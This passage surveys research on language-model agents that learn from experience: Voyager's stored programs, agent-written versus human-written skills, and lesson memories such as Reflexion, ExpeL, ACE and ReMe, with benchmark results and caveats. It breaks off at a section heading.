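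Some of the written rules are doubtful too. Under one rule, emails with crude formatting and obvious signs of fraud are genuine, and those with plausible stories are deceptive. This helped the agent recognise a legitimate spam-filter report that quoted several scam messages, but an agent that applied the rule to ordinary mail would trust obvious scams. Dong and Shang warn that noisy or biased feedback can entrench a false distinction, and they recommend that experts review the entries in medicine and law.

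## Voyager: a library of programs the agent wrote itself

Memento stores old plans as text, so its language model has to adapt them and carry them out again for every new task. An agent can also store a procedure as a program and run it when needed. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that plays Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players dig up materials and craft them into better tools.

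### From a proposed task to a stored program

Voyager doesn't see the screen. It reads a text description of its inventory, health, position and surroundings, and it acts by running JavaScript programs that control its character. Wang and colleagues supplied some basic functions, such as mining a block or crafting an item. Voyager then repeats a loop:

1. **Propose a task.** GPT-4 reads the current situation and the lists of completed and failed tasks, then suggests something new that isn't too hard.
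2. **Find earlier programs.** GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes general advice on how to do the task. Voyager turns this advice and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding and fetches the five stored programs with the most similar descriptions.
3. **Write a program.** GPT-4 writes a new function, which can call the basic functions and the programs it has just been given.
4. **Run it and read the errors.** The game may report that a stone shovel needs two more sticks, or the program may crash because it asks for an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft.
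5. **Check success.** A separate call to GPT-4 compares the task with the character's new state. If the task isn't done, it suggests what to change. Voyager makes up to four attempts before it moves on.
6. **Store the program.** After a success, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and Voyager files the program under the embedding of that description.

Programs in the library can call earlier ones. For example, smeltFiveRawIron checks the inventory for a furnace and, if there is none, calls an earlier program named craftFurnace. It then places the furnace in a free space beside the character and smelts five pieces of raw iron with coal. GPT-4 didn't have to work out again how to make a furnace, and later programs can call smeltFiveRawIron in the same way.

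### Programs and macro-operators

Like a STRIPS macro-operator, a Voyager program can become a step in a longer one, but it is more flexible because it can contain conditions and loops. Each added macro-operator gives a planner more options to search, whereas GPT-4 is given only five programs at a time, however large Voyager's library grows. The risk is that retrieval misses the right program.

STRIPS and Voyager differ mainly in how they determine when a stored procedure will work. STRIPS derived the preconditions of a saved plan from proofs, which held as long as its model of the world was correct. Voyager doesn't prove the preconditions of its programs. It instructs GPT-4 to check for required items and write reusable functions, but GPT-4 doesn't always comply. For example, the program smeltFiveRawIron never checks whether the character has any raw iron or coal, and the number five is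 fixed in the code.

Another stored program, craftWoodenPlanks, contains a bug. It checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. But it never checks the inventory again, so it has no record of which kind of wood the character has, and the crafting step fails. The program works whenever the character already has a log, so a success check can't reveal the bug unless the test starts without a log.

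Voyager's reliability therefore depends on a language model's judgment of a single run. The checker sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the character had killed a spider. The check also limits what Voyager can learn. Wang and colleagues excluded building and placing tasks because the checker would have needed to see the screen to judge them.

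### What the library added in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other language-model agents, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflections on mistakes, and AutoGPT divides a goal into smaller ones. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far.

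The game's tools come in levels, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. The table gives the number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level, averaged over three runs. ReAct and Reflexion never reached the wood level.

| Tool level | AutoGPT | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | Never | Never | 102, in one run of three |

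Voyager reached the wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, but the library contributed little to that speed, because the version without it was almost as fast. The library began to help at the iron level, where there were more earlier programs to build on. Later in the run, the number of new items also levelled off in the version without the library.

In another test, the researchers kept the library but put the character in a new world with an empty inventory. The four tasks were to make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and to fill a bucket with lava. The library mainly made Voyager faster. With it, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without it, Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 and took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a weaker agent, failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library.

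Other parts of the design mattered at least as much. Removing the success check cut the number of items found by 73%, and proposing tasks in random order cut it by 93%. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. These results are from 2023 and are based on few runs and a model that newer ones have far surpassed, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to current agents.

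### Web agents that write their own functions

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to websites. Its agent explores a site before anyone gives it a task. A language model proposes a skill to practise, the agent tries it, and a model judges the attempt in a separate call. After a success, the model writes a Python function that repeats the steps. The agent then tests the function, with made-up inputs if it needs any, and corrects it if it fails.

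One such function identifies a pill on Drugs.com from its imprint, colour and shape. According to its notes, an early version failed because several buttons matched "Search", so the agent specified the button more precisely. Later functions call earlier ones. For instance, a function that filters search results first calls one that closes a pop-up window.

Zheng and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on five simulated websites, after it had practiced for 160 rounds on each site. Its success rate with GPT-4o rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% when it used functions that GPT-4o had written. On 57 tasks on four live websites, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, although one site showed no gain.

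Zheng and colleagues also gave the agent functions that people had written for the WebArena sites. The agent's own functions did about as well as these on the forum and the shop, where the human-written functions covered less of what the site could do. They did worse on the code-hosting and map sites, which had extensive official functions. The agent sometimes failed even when it had a suitable function. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it overlooked its function for searching recipes. In another task it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing.

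Such mistakes matter less if the agent can recover from them. *WebXSkill* (2026) describes an agent using GPT-5 that called a stored function to post in a forum. The function opened the form, chose the forum, filled in the text and submitted it. The agent corrected the inputs after the first call and finished the task in three steps. The system can instead show the agent a skill's steps as guidance and let it carry them out itself.

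Agents can write functions during their tasks as well as in practice beforehand. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) presents an agent that writes programs from its successful attempts as it works through WebArena. *WALT* (2025) argues that skills taken only from successful runs can be brittle and tend to record what an agent can already do, so its agent looks for each website's useful functions in advance. This objection also applies well outside the web, as later comparisons with human-written skills show.

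### Self-written and human-written skills

By 2026, "skill" usually meant a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, a format Anthropic introduced for its commercial agents. Both people and agents can write these folders, so human-written and agent-written skills can be compared directly.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including scientific data analysis and office work. Each task comes with human-written skills and an automatic test of the result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The researchers also had three agents write their own skills.

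*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of generating skills on 20 tasks, presented in 100 versions with different data or wording. Six models from Anthropic and Google wrote the skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied them. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent first attempts a task and then writes a skill from its own run. Lin, Li and colleagues tested this method on 75 SkillsBench tasks and on SkillLearnBench.

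The table gives success rates in per cent. For Lin and colleagues' SkillsBench tasks, the figure is an average score that allows partial credit.

| Study and agent | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Li and colleagues: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Li and colleagues: Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |
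| Zhong and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 27.3 to 31.1 | 74.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, SkillsBench tasks: MUSE with GPT-5.5 | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, SkillLearnBench: MUSE with GPT-5.5 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 72.0 |

Human-written skills did best in every comparison. The gap was very large in Zhong and colleagues' study, partly because they kept only tasks that the agent couldn't reliably solve without a skill but could solve with a human-written one.

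The studies' results conflict on whether self-written skills are better than none. The clearest conflict is between two tests of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the same GPT-5.5 model. Its own skills lowered its success rate by 11.3 points in Li and colleagues' test, but raised its score by 2.7 points in Lin and colleagues' test, which used many of the same tasks.

The most likely explanation is that only Lin and colleagues let the agent learn from doing the task. In Li and colleagues' test, one session wrote the skill and a fresh one used it. The first session could inspect the task's files but was told not to solve the task, so its skills contained mostly the model's existing assumptions about such work, with little or no experience to correct them.

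Li and colleagues examined some of the failures and found that the content of the skills was only part of the problem:

- In 10 of 12 runs they examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned the skills it had been given.
- In some Claude Code runs, where both sessions shared one trial, writing the skill took up the effort needed for the task. In one, the agent had already produced a correct file while writing the skill, but it never submitted it.
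- For a task about the mass of a scanned object, a self-written skill wrongly insisted that the measurements were in millimetres. The agent trusted it, and its answer was off by a factor of 1,000.

The researchers later changed the test for that last task to accept millimetres as well, so the failure was partly due to the original test. A few runs were missing, but even if all of them had succeeded, the three agents would still have done worse with their own skills than with none. The size of the loss is less certain. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of SkillsBench, with different agents and 86 tasks.

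### When a self-written skill brings nothing

Lin and colleagues' agent could write a usable skill for only 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, it scored 85.2% with its own skills, 81.2% with human-written ones and 74.9% with none. For example, without a skill, the agent succeeded in two of five attempts to program a car's cruise control. It succeeded in all five with a skill that recorded the right equations, settings and file format.

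The other 28 tasks explain why human-written skills still scored higher overall. The published averages imply that the agent scored zero on all of them without skills and about 24% with human-written ones. The agent had no successful runs to learn from, whereas a person could supply the missing method. Self-written skills made the agent more consistent at tasks it could sometimes do, but did not help with those it could never do. This fits both *WALT*'s objection and *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), which classifies how agents used skills drawn from past runs. The skill steadied the procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied explicit knowledge in only 4.5%.

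The success on the 47 tasks also needs a caveat. The agent reused each skill on the same task it came from, so a skill can contain details that amount to the answer. Li and colleagues found a self-written skill that named the exact faulty parts of a web page and the items that the test would check. SkillLearnBench is a better test of reuse because it varies the data and wording. On that benchmark, Lin and colleagues' agent gained only 5 points from its own skills.

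Reuse can still save time and money. Lin and colleagues' agent used a median of 364,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, to write a skill. Using the skill then cut a typical run from 579,000 tokens to 499,000, so it would take about five runs to save as many tokens as the agent spent writing it. Writing the skill took less than three minutes and made a run almost five minutes shorter, so a single run recovered the time.

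Zhong and colleagues found that the self-written skills contained, on average, only 37% to 41% of the key points needed for the tasks, against 93% for the human-written ones. The self-written skills weren't too closely tied to one example, since they did about as well on new versions of a task as on the version they came from, but they left out much of the method. Almost all of them were plain instructions, whereas about a third of the human-written skills included scripts. When these models could choose the format, they seldom wrote programs like the ones Voyager stored.

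On tasks such as organising messy files and running a temperature simulation, the agent succeeded 16.7% of the time without skills, but only 4.2% to 15.3% of the time with skills generated by any of the four methods. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a rigid procedure gets in the way when a task doesn't match it. In SkillsBench, human-written skills also lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the model followed a general recipe instead of a better approach it would have chosen by itself.

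A good skill may help much less if the agent has to find it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) repeated 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The benefit of human-written skills fell substantially when the agent had to decide which ones to load, and when it had to search for them among 34,000 others.

A stronger model doesn't reliably solve these problems. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 skills and the older GPT-4o wrote 384, and a language model rated GPT-5.3-Codex's skills higher. But that rating measures how a skill reads, and when Zhong and colleagues measured success on the tasks, they found no consistent advantage for skills from larger models.

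Outside information can help more than another round of revision. Zhong and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds on office tasks such as filling in court forms. Its success rate rose briefly and then fell sharply when it had only its own attempts to learn from, but kept rising when it could question a teacher with access to the human-written skills. Across all six models and all tasks, however, average success was lower with teacher-guided skills (27.5%) than with skills revised alone (31.1%). One reason may be that the agent used the teacher-guided skills less often.

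Revision without any feedback can make a good skill worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote skills written by human experts. Each model also wrote ten skills from a one-sentence topic, to show what it would have written on its own. Over the first few rounds, the experts' skills became more like the model's own. After 30 rounds, the models had kept 84.2% of the points they would have included themselves, but only 23.1% of those that only the expert had supplied. Success rates had fallen on all three benchmarks.

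## Reflexion, ExpeL and ACE: lessons written in ordinary language

Many language agents store lessons, which are general pieces of advice that a model has drawn from trajectories. A lesson is shorter than a skill, which describes a whole procedure. A language model can write one in a single call, without the proof that STRIPS and PRODIGY require or the working program that Voyager requires. But the lesson may be false, or it may miss the detail that decided the outcome. Since 2023, researchers have tried to give agents better evidence for their lessons and to stop them from losing good lessons later.

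### Reflexion: a comment before the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the simplest method. The agent retries a task it has failed, with its own comments on the failure in its instructions:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether it succeeded. Depending on the task, the evaluator compares the answer with the correct one, applies a fixed rule, runs tests or asks a language model.
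3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a reflection on what went wrong.
4. The agent adds the reflection to its instructions and starts again. It keeps at most the last three reflections, to save room in the context window.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded within a few steps on its second attempt.

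In the same reflection, the agent wrongly blamed its failure on looking for the mug before the lamp. It picked up the mug first again in the successful attempt. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which applies only to that room.

Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, a gain of 22 percentage points over retrying without reflections. For programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests to decide whether a program worked. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. It fell because 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

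Another experiment measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single try. Reflections without tests lowered that to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when to stop and damaged programs that were already correct. Tests without reflections left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Reflections also didn't help on WebShop, a simulated shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving.

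### ExpeL: a shared list with votes

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies lessons from one task to others. The agent practises on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry its failures, and saves all the trajectories. GPT-4 then reads them in small groups. Some groups pair a failure with a success on the same task, which helps show what made the difference. Others contain successes on different tasks, which may share useful patterns.

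After each group, GPT-4 updates a single list of lessons by adding a lesson, editing one, or voting for or against one. A new lesson starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote in favour raises the count by one, a vote against lowers it by one, and the program deletes any lesson whose count reaches zero. The votes reflect GPT-4's opinion of a lesson after reading more trajectories. ExpeL doesn't measure whether the agent does better with the lesson than without it.

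The agent gets one attempt at each new task, with the whole list of lessons and the most similar successful trajectories in its instructions. One lesson was to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. With the lessons, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, instead of starting with drawers, countertops and cabinets as it had before.

ExpeL raised the success rate from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Lessons alone worked better than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%), while trajectories alone worked better on ALFWorld (55% against 50%). The chores in ALFWorld require an exact sequence of actions, so a full example is probably more useful there than general advice. After GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA lessons using a few examples, they also raised accuracy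 in checking factual claims from 63% to 70%.

On HotpotQA, ExpeL scored 39% with its own lessons and 32% with lessons the researchers had written by hand. Later results for skills were the reverse, perhaps because searching Wikipedia needs little specialised knowledge. GPT-3.5 carried out the tasks, while GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote ExpeL's own lessons. When GPT-3.5 wrote them too, the score was only 32%, so most of the gain depended on using GPT-4 to write the lessons.

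### Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory

ExpeL uses both lessons and examples, whereas Synapse uses only whole trajectories. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes a web agent whose memory begins as a text explaining built-in actions such as clicking and typing. After a task, a language model reads the instruction and the steps taken, writes out a reusable routine and adds it to that text.

The routines come from successful attempts, with the specifics replaced by parameters. A record of cancelling order 1042 for one customer might become "open the orders page, search for {order number}, open the result and click Cancel". STRIPS used proofs to choose the parameters, but here the model chooses them by reading the record, so it can keep an incidental detail or remove one that mattered.

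In a later test on ALFWorld with GPT-4o, Agent Workflow Memory did better than ExpeL. A comparison by Ouyang and colleagues shows that, with newer models, Agent Workflow Memory has been less consistently better than no memory. The table gives success rates on WebArena in per cent.

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Whole trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
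| Routines (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Strategies and warnings (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank with five attempts per task | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

Stored routines raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.6 points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with them than with no memory and took 8.9 steps per task instead of 8.0. Storing whole trajectories added 0.9 to 1.6 points. Only ReasoningBank's notes gave a sizeable gain with all three models.

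### What a failure can teach

ReasoningBank is also the only one of these memories that learns from failed attempts, which Ouyang and colleagues regard as one of its main strengths. The table can't confirm that, because ReasoningBank's entries also differ from those in the other two memories in form and level of detail.

In the last row of the table, the agent has more evidence for each note because it makes five attempts at the same task and compares them before writing anything. Comparing them helps it find what the successful attempts had in common and discard explanations that fit only one of them. This added another 2.4 to 3.0 points but required five times as many attempts.

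In *Remember Me, Refine Me*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether learning from failures helps. Their system, ReMe, starts with a store of lessons from practice tasks and can add to it during use. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which agents call software functions over several turns, a small model succeeded 40.3% of the time without memory. Its success rate was 40.8% when it stored lessons from every new attempt, including failures, and 44.3% when it stored lessons only from new successes.

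The researchers suspect that a single failed attempt seldom reveals why it failed. After a failure, their agent therefore draws a provisional lesson, retries the task up to three times using it, and keeps the lesson only if a retry succeeds. This brought the success rate to 45.0%, although a difference of 0.7 points is about as large as the variation between runs.

PRODIGY had proofs of what went wrong, but a language model reading a failed trajectory has to guess, as the agent with the mug and the lamp did. It can check its guess against a successful attempt at the same task, which ExpeL's pairs, ReasoningBank's repeated attempts and ReMe's retries all provide.

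### Dynamic Cheatsheet: notes rewritten during use

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, do without a separate practice phase. Their system maintains one set of notes, M, and updates it after every question, x:

y = Gen(x, M)

M′ = Cur(M, x, y)

Gen is a language model that answers the question with the notes in its prompt. Cur is usually the same model with different instructions. It reads the old notes, the question and the answer y, and writes the new notes, M′. It can add, correct or drop a strategy, but it has no answer key, so it must judge whether y was right. A second version of the method looks up the three most similar past questions and updates the notes before answering.

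The most striking result comes from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles on its own, 19% with the system's instructions but no notes, and 99% with notes. Early on, it wrote a short Python program that tried every combination, and on later puzzles it found the program in its notes and ran it again.

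This test strongly favours memory because one stored item solves every puzzle, but the gain still depended on the model finding that item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic manually, never recorded a general method, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with more varied problems, Claude's score rose from 23% to 50%, or from 7 correct answers to 15 out of 30. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini gained little because they solved too few problems to fill the notes with sound advice and struggled to improve the notes they had.

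Rewriting all the notes each time also risks losing most of their content, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and other everyday tasks. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model shortened the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes.

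### ACE: small edits to a playbook

Their own method, ACE, is designed to prevent such losses. It stores lessons as separate entries in a playbook, which the agent reads before every task. Each entry has an identifier and two counters that record how often it helped and how often it did harm. The work is divided among three roles, all played by the same model in the main experiments:

- The **generator** attempts the task with the playbook in its instructions.
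- The **reflector** studies the attempt and any feedback, explains what went wrong and labels the entries that the generator used as helpful, harmful or neutral.
- The **curator** compares this analysis with the playbook and writes only what is missing.

An ordinary program then inserts the new entries, updates the counters, and merges entries with nearly the same meaning, which it finds by comparing their embeddings. Because a language model never rewrites the whole playbook, one poor summary can't erase everything the agent has learned.

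### One shopping task, step by step

An invented example shows what ACE adds. A user asks the agent to order the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres.

1. The generator searches the shop, sorts the results by price and orders a kettle listed at $18. Delivery costs $9, so the total is $27.
2. The test report says that the total should have been $21. Another kettle cost $21 with free delivery.
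3. The reflector identifies the mistake as comparing list prices, and its cause as the missing delivery charges in the search results.
4. The curator finds nothing about delivery in the playbook and returns one operation:

```
{
  "type": "ADD",
  "section": "strategies_and_hard_rules",
  "content": "When a task asks for the cheapest item, compare total
  costs. Search results leave out delivery, so add each item's
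  delivery charge before choosing."
}
```

The program gives the entry an identifier and stores it with both counters at zero:

```
[shop-00017] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: When a task asks for the
cheapest item, compare total costs. Search results leave out ...
```

The next user wants the cheapest desk lamp. The generator reads the entry, adds the delivery charges and chooses correctly, so the first counter rises to one. A third user wants to collect a toaster from the store. The generator adds delivery charges and picks the wrong toaster, so the second counter rises to one. The curator then adds another entry, which says to ignore delivery charges when the user collects the item.

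The original entry stays unchanged, which protects its details, but the playbook now contains a rule and a separate exception, and the generator has to take both into account. The curator's published instructions allow it to add entries but not to edit or delete them. The program can instead filter out bad entries by their counters.

The kettle lesson also depended on the test report. The order went through without an error message, so only the report gave the reflector reason to suspect a mistake.

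### ACE with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how much ACE relies on such information. In one set of experiments, the agent built its playbook on training tasks before the test. In another, it started with an empty playbook and updated it during the test. The reflector received the correct answers after each attempt in only some runs. The table gives scores in per cent with DeepSeek-V3.1. In FiNER, the model assigns each figure in a financial report to one of 139 categories, and in Formula it carries out financial calculations.

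| Test | No playbook | Built beforehand, answers shown | Built beforehand, no answers | Built during test, answers shown | Built during test, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | Not tested | 56.1 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, ACE gained 17.0 points with correct answers and 14.8 without them. Without the answers, the agent still had useful feedback, because code that misuses an app often fails with an error message. A wrong category in FiNER produces no error message, and ACE gained 7.6 points there with answers and 0.4 without. When it built the FiNER playbook during the test without answers, it scored 3.4 points lower than with no playbook.

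Three other models, including GPT-5.1, instead gained between 1.1 and 3.9 points on FiNER under the same conditions. But Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the FiNER score of all four models when it was not given the correct answers.

Tests of ACE's parts suggest that making small edits to the playbook matters more than dividing the work among three roles. On the easier half of AppWorld, the agent averaged 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when a model rewrote the playbook each time, and 70.3% with small additions. Without the separate reflector and the repeated passes through the training tasks, ACE still kept 12.7 of the 17.0 points it had gained on AppWorld as a whole.

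ACE can also tolerate some bad lessons. When Zhang and colleagues instructed the reflector to give deliberately harmful advice at every fifth step on FiNER, the agent still scored 76.1%. With harmful advice at every step, the score fell to 66.7%. But in the milder test, the other four steps in five still drew on correct answers. An agent without an answer key might repeat the same mistake with nothing to counteract it.

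Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed notes than with short summaries. Their results only partly support this. On FiNER, a playbook limited to 10,000 tokens scored 78.6%, about the same as the 78.3% with a limit of 100,000. They also acknowledge that some tasks need only a short instruction, and that the Game of 24 may need only one rule.

A long playbook adds to the cost of running an agent. On AppWorld, the agent read an average of 366,000 tokens per task with ACE's playbook, compared with 172,000 without it. Much of that text is identical from one call to the next, so the model's provider can reuse its earlier processing. In a test with GPT-5.1, such reuse covered 92% of the input and cut the input's cost by 83%.

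### ReMe: a small model with memory against a larger one

ACE gives the agent its playbook for every task, while ReMe retrieves five lessons. To build ReMe's initial store, the agent attempts each training task eight times. A model compares the best and worst attempts and writes lessons, each with a description of when to use it. ReMe searches by these descriptions, which worked better than searching by the original tasks. It then rewrites the lessons it finds as guidance for the new task.

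In one example, a user wanted to buy Apple shares at the market price. Without memory, the agent made up a price and the order failed. With a stored lesson to look up the current price first, the agent completed the purchase.

Cao and colleagues tested ReMe with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on BFCL-V3 and AppWorld. The number in each model's name is roughly how many billions of weights it has. The table gives the average score across the two benchmarks, in per cent.

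| Model | Average success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no memory | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with ReMe | 34.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, no memory | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-14B with ReMe | 44.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no memory | 40.9 | 61.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter model with memory and the 14-billion one without it perform roughly equally. The smaller model is 0.4 points ahead on the chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but 0.7 points behind on a single attempt. The researchers say the smaller model outperforms the larger one, which is true only on the first measure. The next size up gives clearer evidence, since the 14-billion model with memory beat the 32-billion one on both measures.

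These comparisons are between smaller models that had practised and larger models that had no chance to. The table also leaves out the cost of the smaller models' eight attempts at every training task and of the extra calls that rewrite the lessons.

ReMe also deletes a lesson if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and succeeded in no more than half of those tasks. On BFCL-V3, this raised the average success rate from 45.0% to 45.2% and the chance of at least one success from 64.7% to 68.0%.

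The rule's result depends on how hard the tasks are as well as how useful the lesson is. On AppWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model with memory succeeded in only about 25% of its attempts, so a harmless lesson retrieved for typical tasks would fall well below the 50% threshold. On easy tasks, a useless lesson could stay indefinitely because the agent would usually succeed anyway.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, come closer to PRODIGY's idea of measuring what each item contributes. During training, their system runs the same model on a task with and without the retrieved lessons, and calculates a reward:

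r = (s_with − s_without) + η · s_with

Here s is the task score, and η sets how much the final score counts in addition to the improvement. If the model succeeds both with and without the lessons, the improvement is zero. The system uses the reward to update a value for each retrieved lesson and to train a small retrieval model, much as Memento trains its selector. It must run every training task twice, and, as in Memento, the reward doesn't show which of several retrieved items helped.

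### Giving one model's memory to another

Any model can read a lesson written in English, but weights are usually useless outside the model they were trained in. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a weaker model could benefit from a stronger one's experience by giving Qwen2.5-14B the memory that GPT-4o had built on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks. Qwen's completion rate rose by 5%, and it needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. It also improved on ALFWorld.

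ReMe showed a similar effect when the stronger model's only role was to write the lessons. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 44.5% of BFCL-V3 attempts with lessons it had written itself, and on 47.8% with lessons from the 32-billion-parameter model. In both studies, as in ExpeL, the lessons passed from a stronger model to a weaker one.

The model reading the lessons still has to be able to use them. Feng and colleagues tested ExpeL with two small Llama models on ten sets of questions, most of them about general knowledge, mathematics and programming. ExpeL raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 60.4% to 74.5%, but left the 3-billion-parameter model at 51.5%, slightly below its 51.9% without memory. On one set of programming problems, the smaller model's score fell from 43.6% to 20.5%. When Feng and colleagues moved their own system to a different model, moving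 the stored lessons and the trained retrieval model together worked best and came closest to the results of training afresh for the new model.

Memp also compared storing whole trajectories, storing short scripts that summarise them, and storing both. With GPT-4o on ALFWorld's test tasks, success rose from 42.1% without memory to 56.4% with scripts, 74.3% with trajectories and 77.9% with both. Trajectories beat scripts on the test tasks with all three models, by 8 to 18 points, contrary to Fang and colleagues' conclusion that scripts generalise better to new tasks.

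Whole trajectories helped Memp far more than they helped Synapse on WebArena. One likely reason is that Memp took correct trajectories from the benchmark's training set for this comparison. The comparison therefore tested how well a model can use good examples more than how well an agent learns from its own attempts.

On TravelPlanner, memory improved the common sense of GPT-4o's plans but lowered their score for meeting firm requirements, such as the traveller's budget. With both forms of memory, that score fell from 12.9% to 9.8%, and with scripts alone it fell to 5.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also fell, from 33.1% to 30.1%, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 7.3% to 14.2%. The stored plans may have drawn GPT-4o and Claude towards choices that had suited earlier travellers.

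### Altrina: records for each step

*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (Bi, Hu and Nasir, 2025) describes Altrina, a web agent that searches its memory before each action, whereas all the systems discussed so far retrieve their lessons when a task begins. Each record in Altrina's memory contains the agent's goal and internal state, the action it took, and the state of the web page before and after that action, but no written lesson.

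To choose an action, Altrina first finds records of pages similar to the current one, based on how many elements the pages share and how close they are in length. It then ranks these records by how closely the agent's goal and internal state at the time match its current ones, so a record can help with a single form or menu even when the overall task is new.

Bi and colleagues, who developed Altrina, tested it on 112 everyday tasks on copies of 11 popular websites. They ran every task five times with each of five models. The table gives averages across the models.

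| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all attempts | 40.3% | 44.1% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Reliability: success rate on those tasks | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Average steps on those tasks | 25.2 | 20.2 |

Reliability is much higher than the overall success rate because it covers only tasks that the agent solved at least once. The first figure in each column is roughly the product of the next two. If memory had improved only reliability, the overall rate would have risen to about 42.4%, so more than half of the gain came from repeating successes more consistently and the rest from solving more tasks. *Demystifying Agent Skills* found a similar pattern in skills drawn from past runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks solved at least once even fell slightly, from 60.7% to 59.8%.

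Altrina took a fifth fewer steps with memory, which saves time and money on every successful run. But the paper doesn't identify which tasks the stored records came from, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

### Why these tests favour memory

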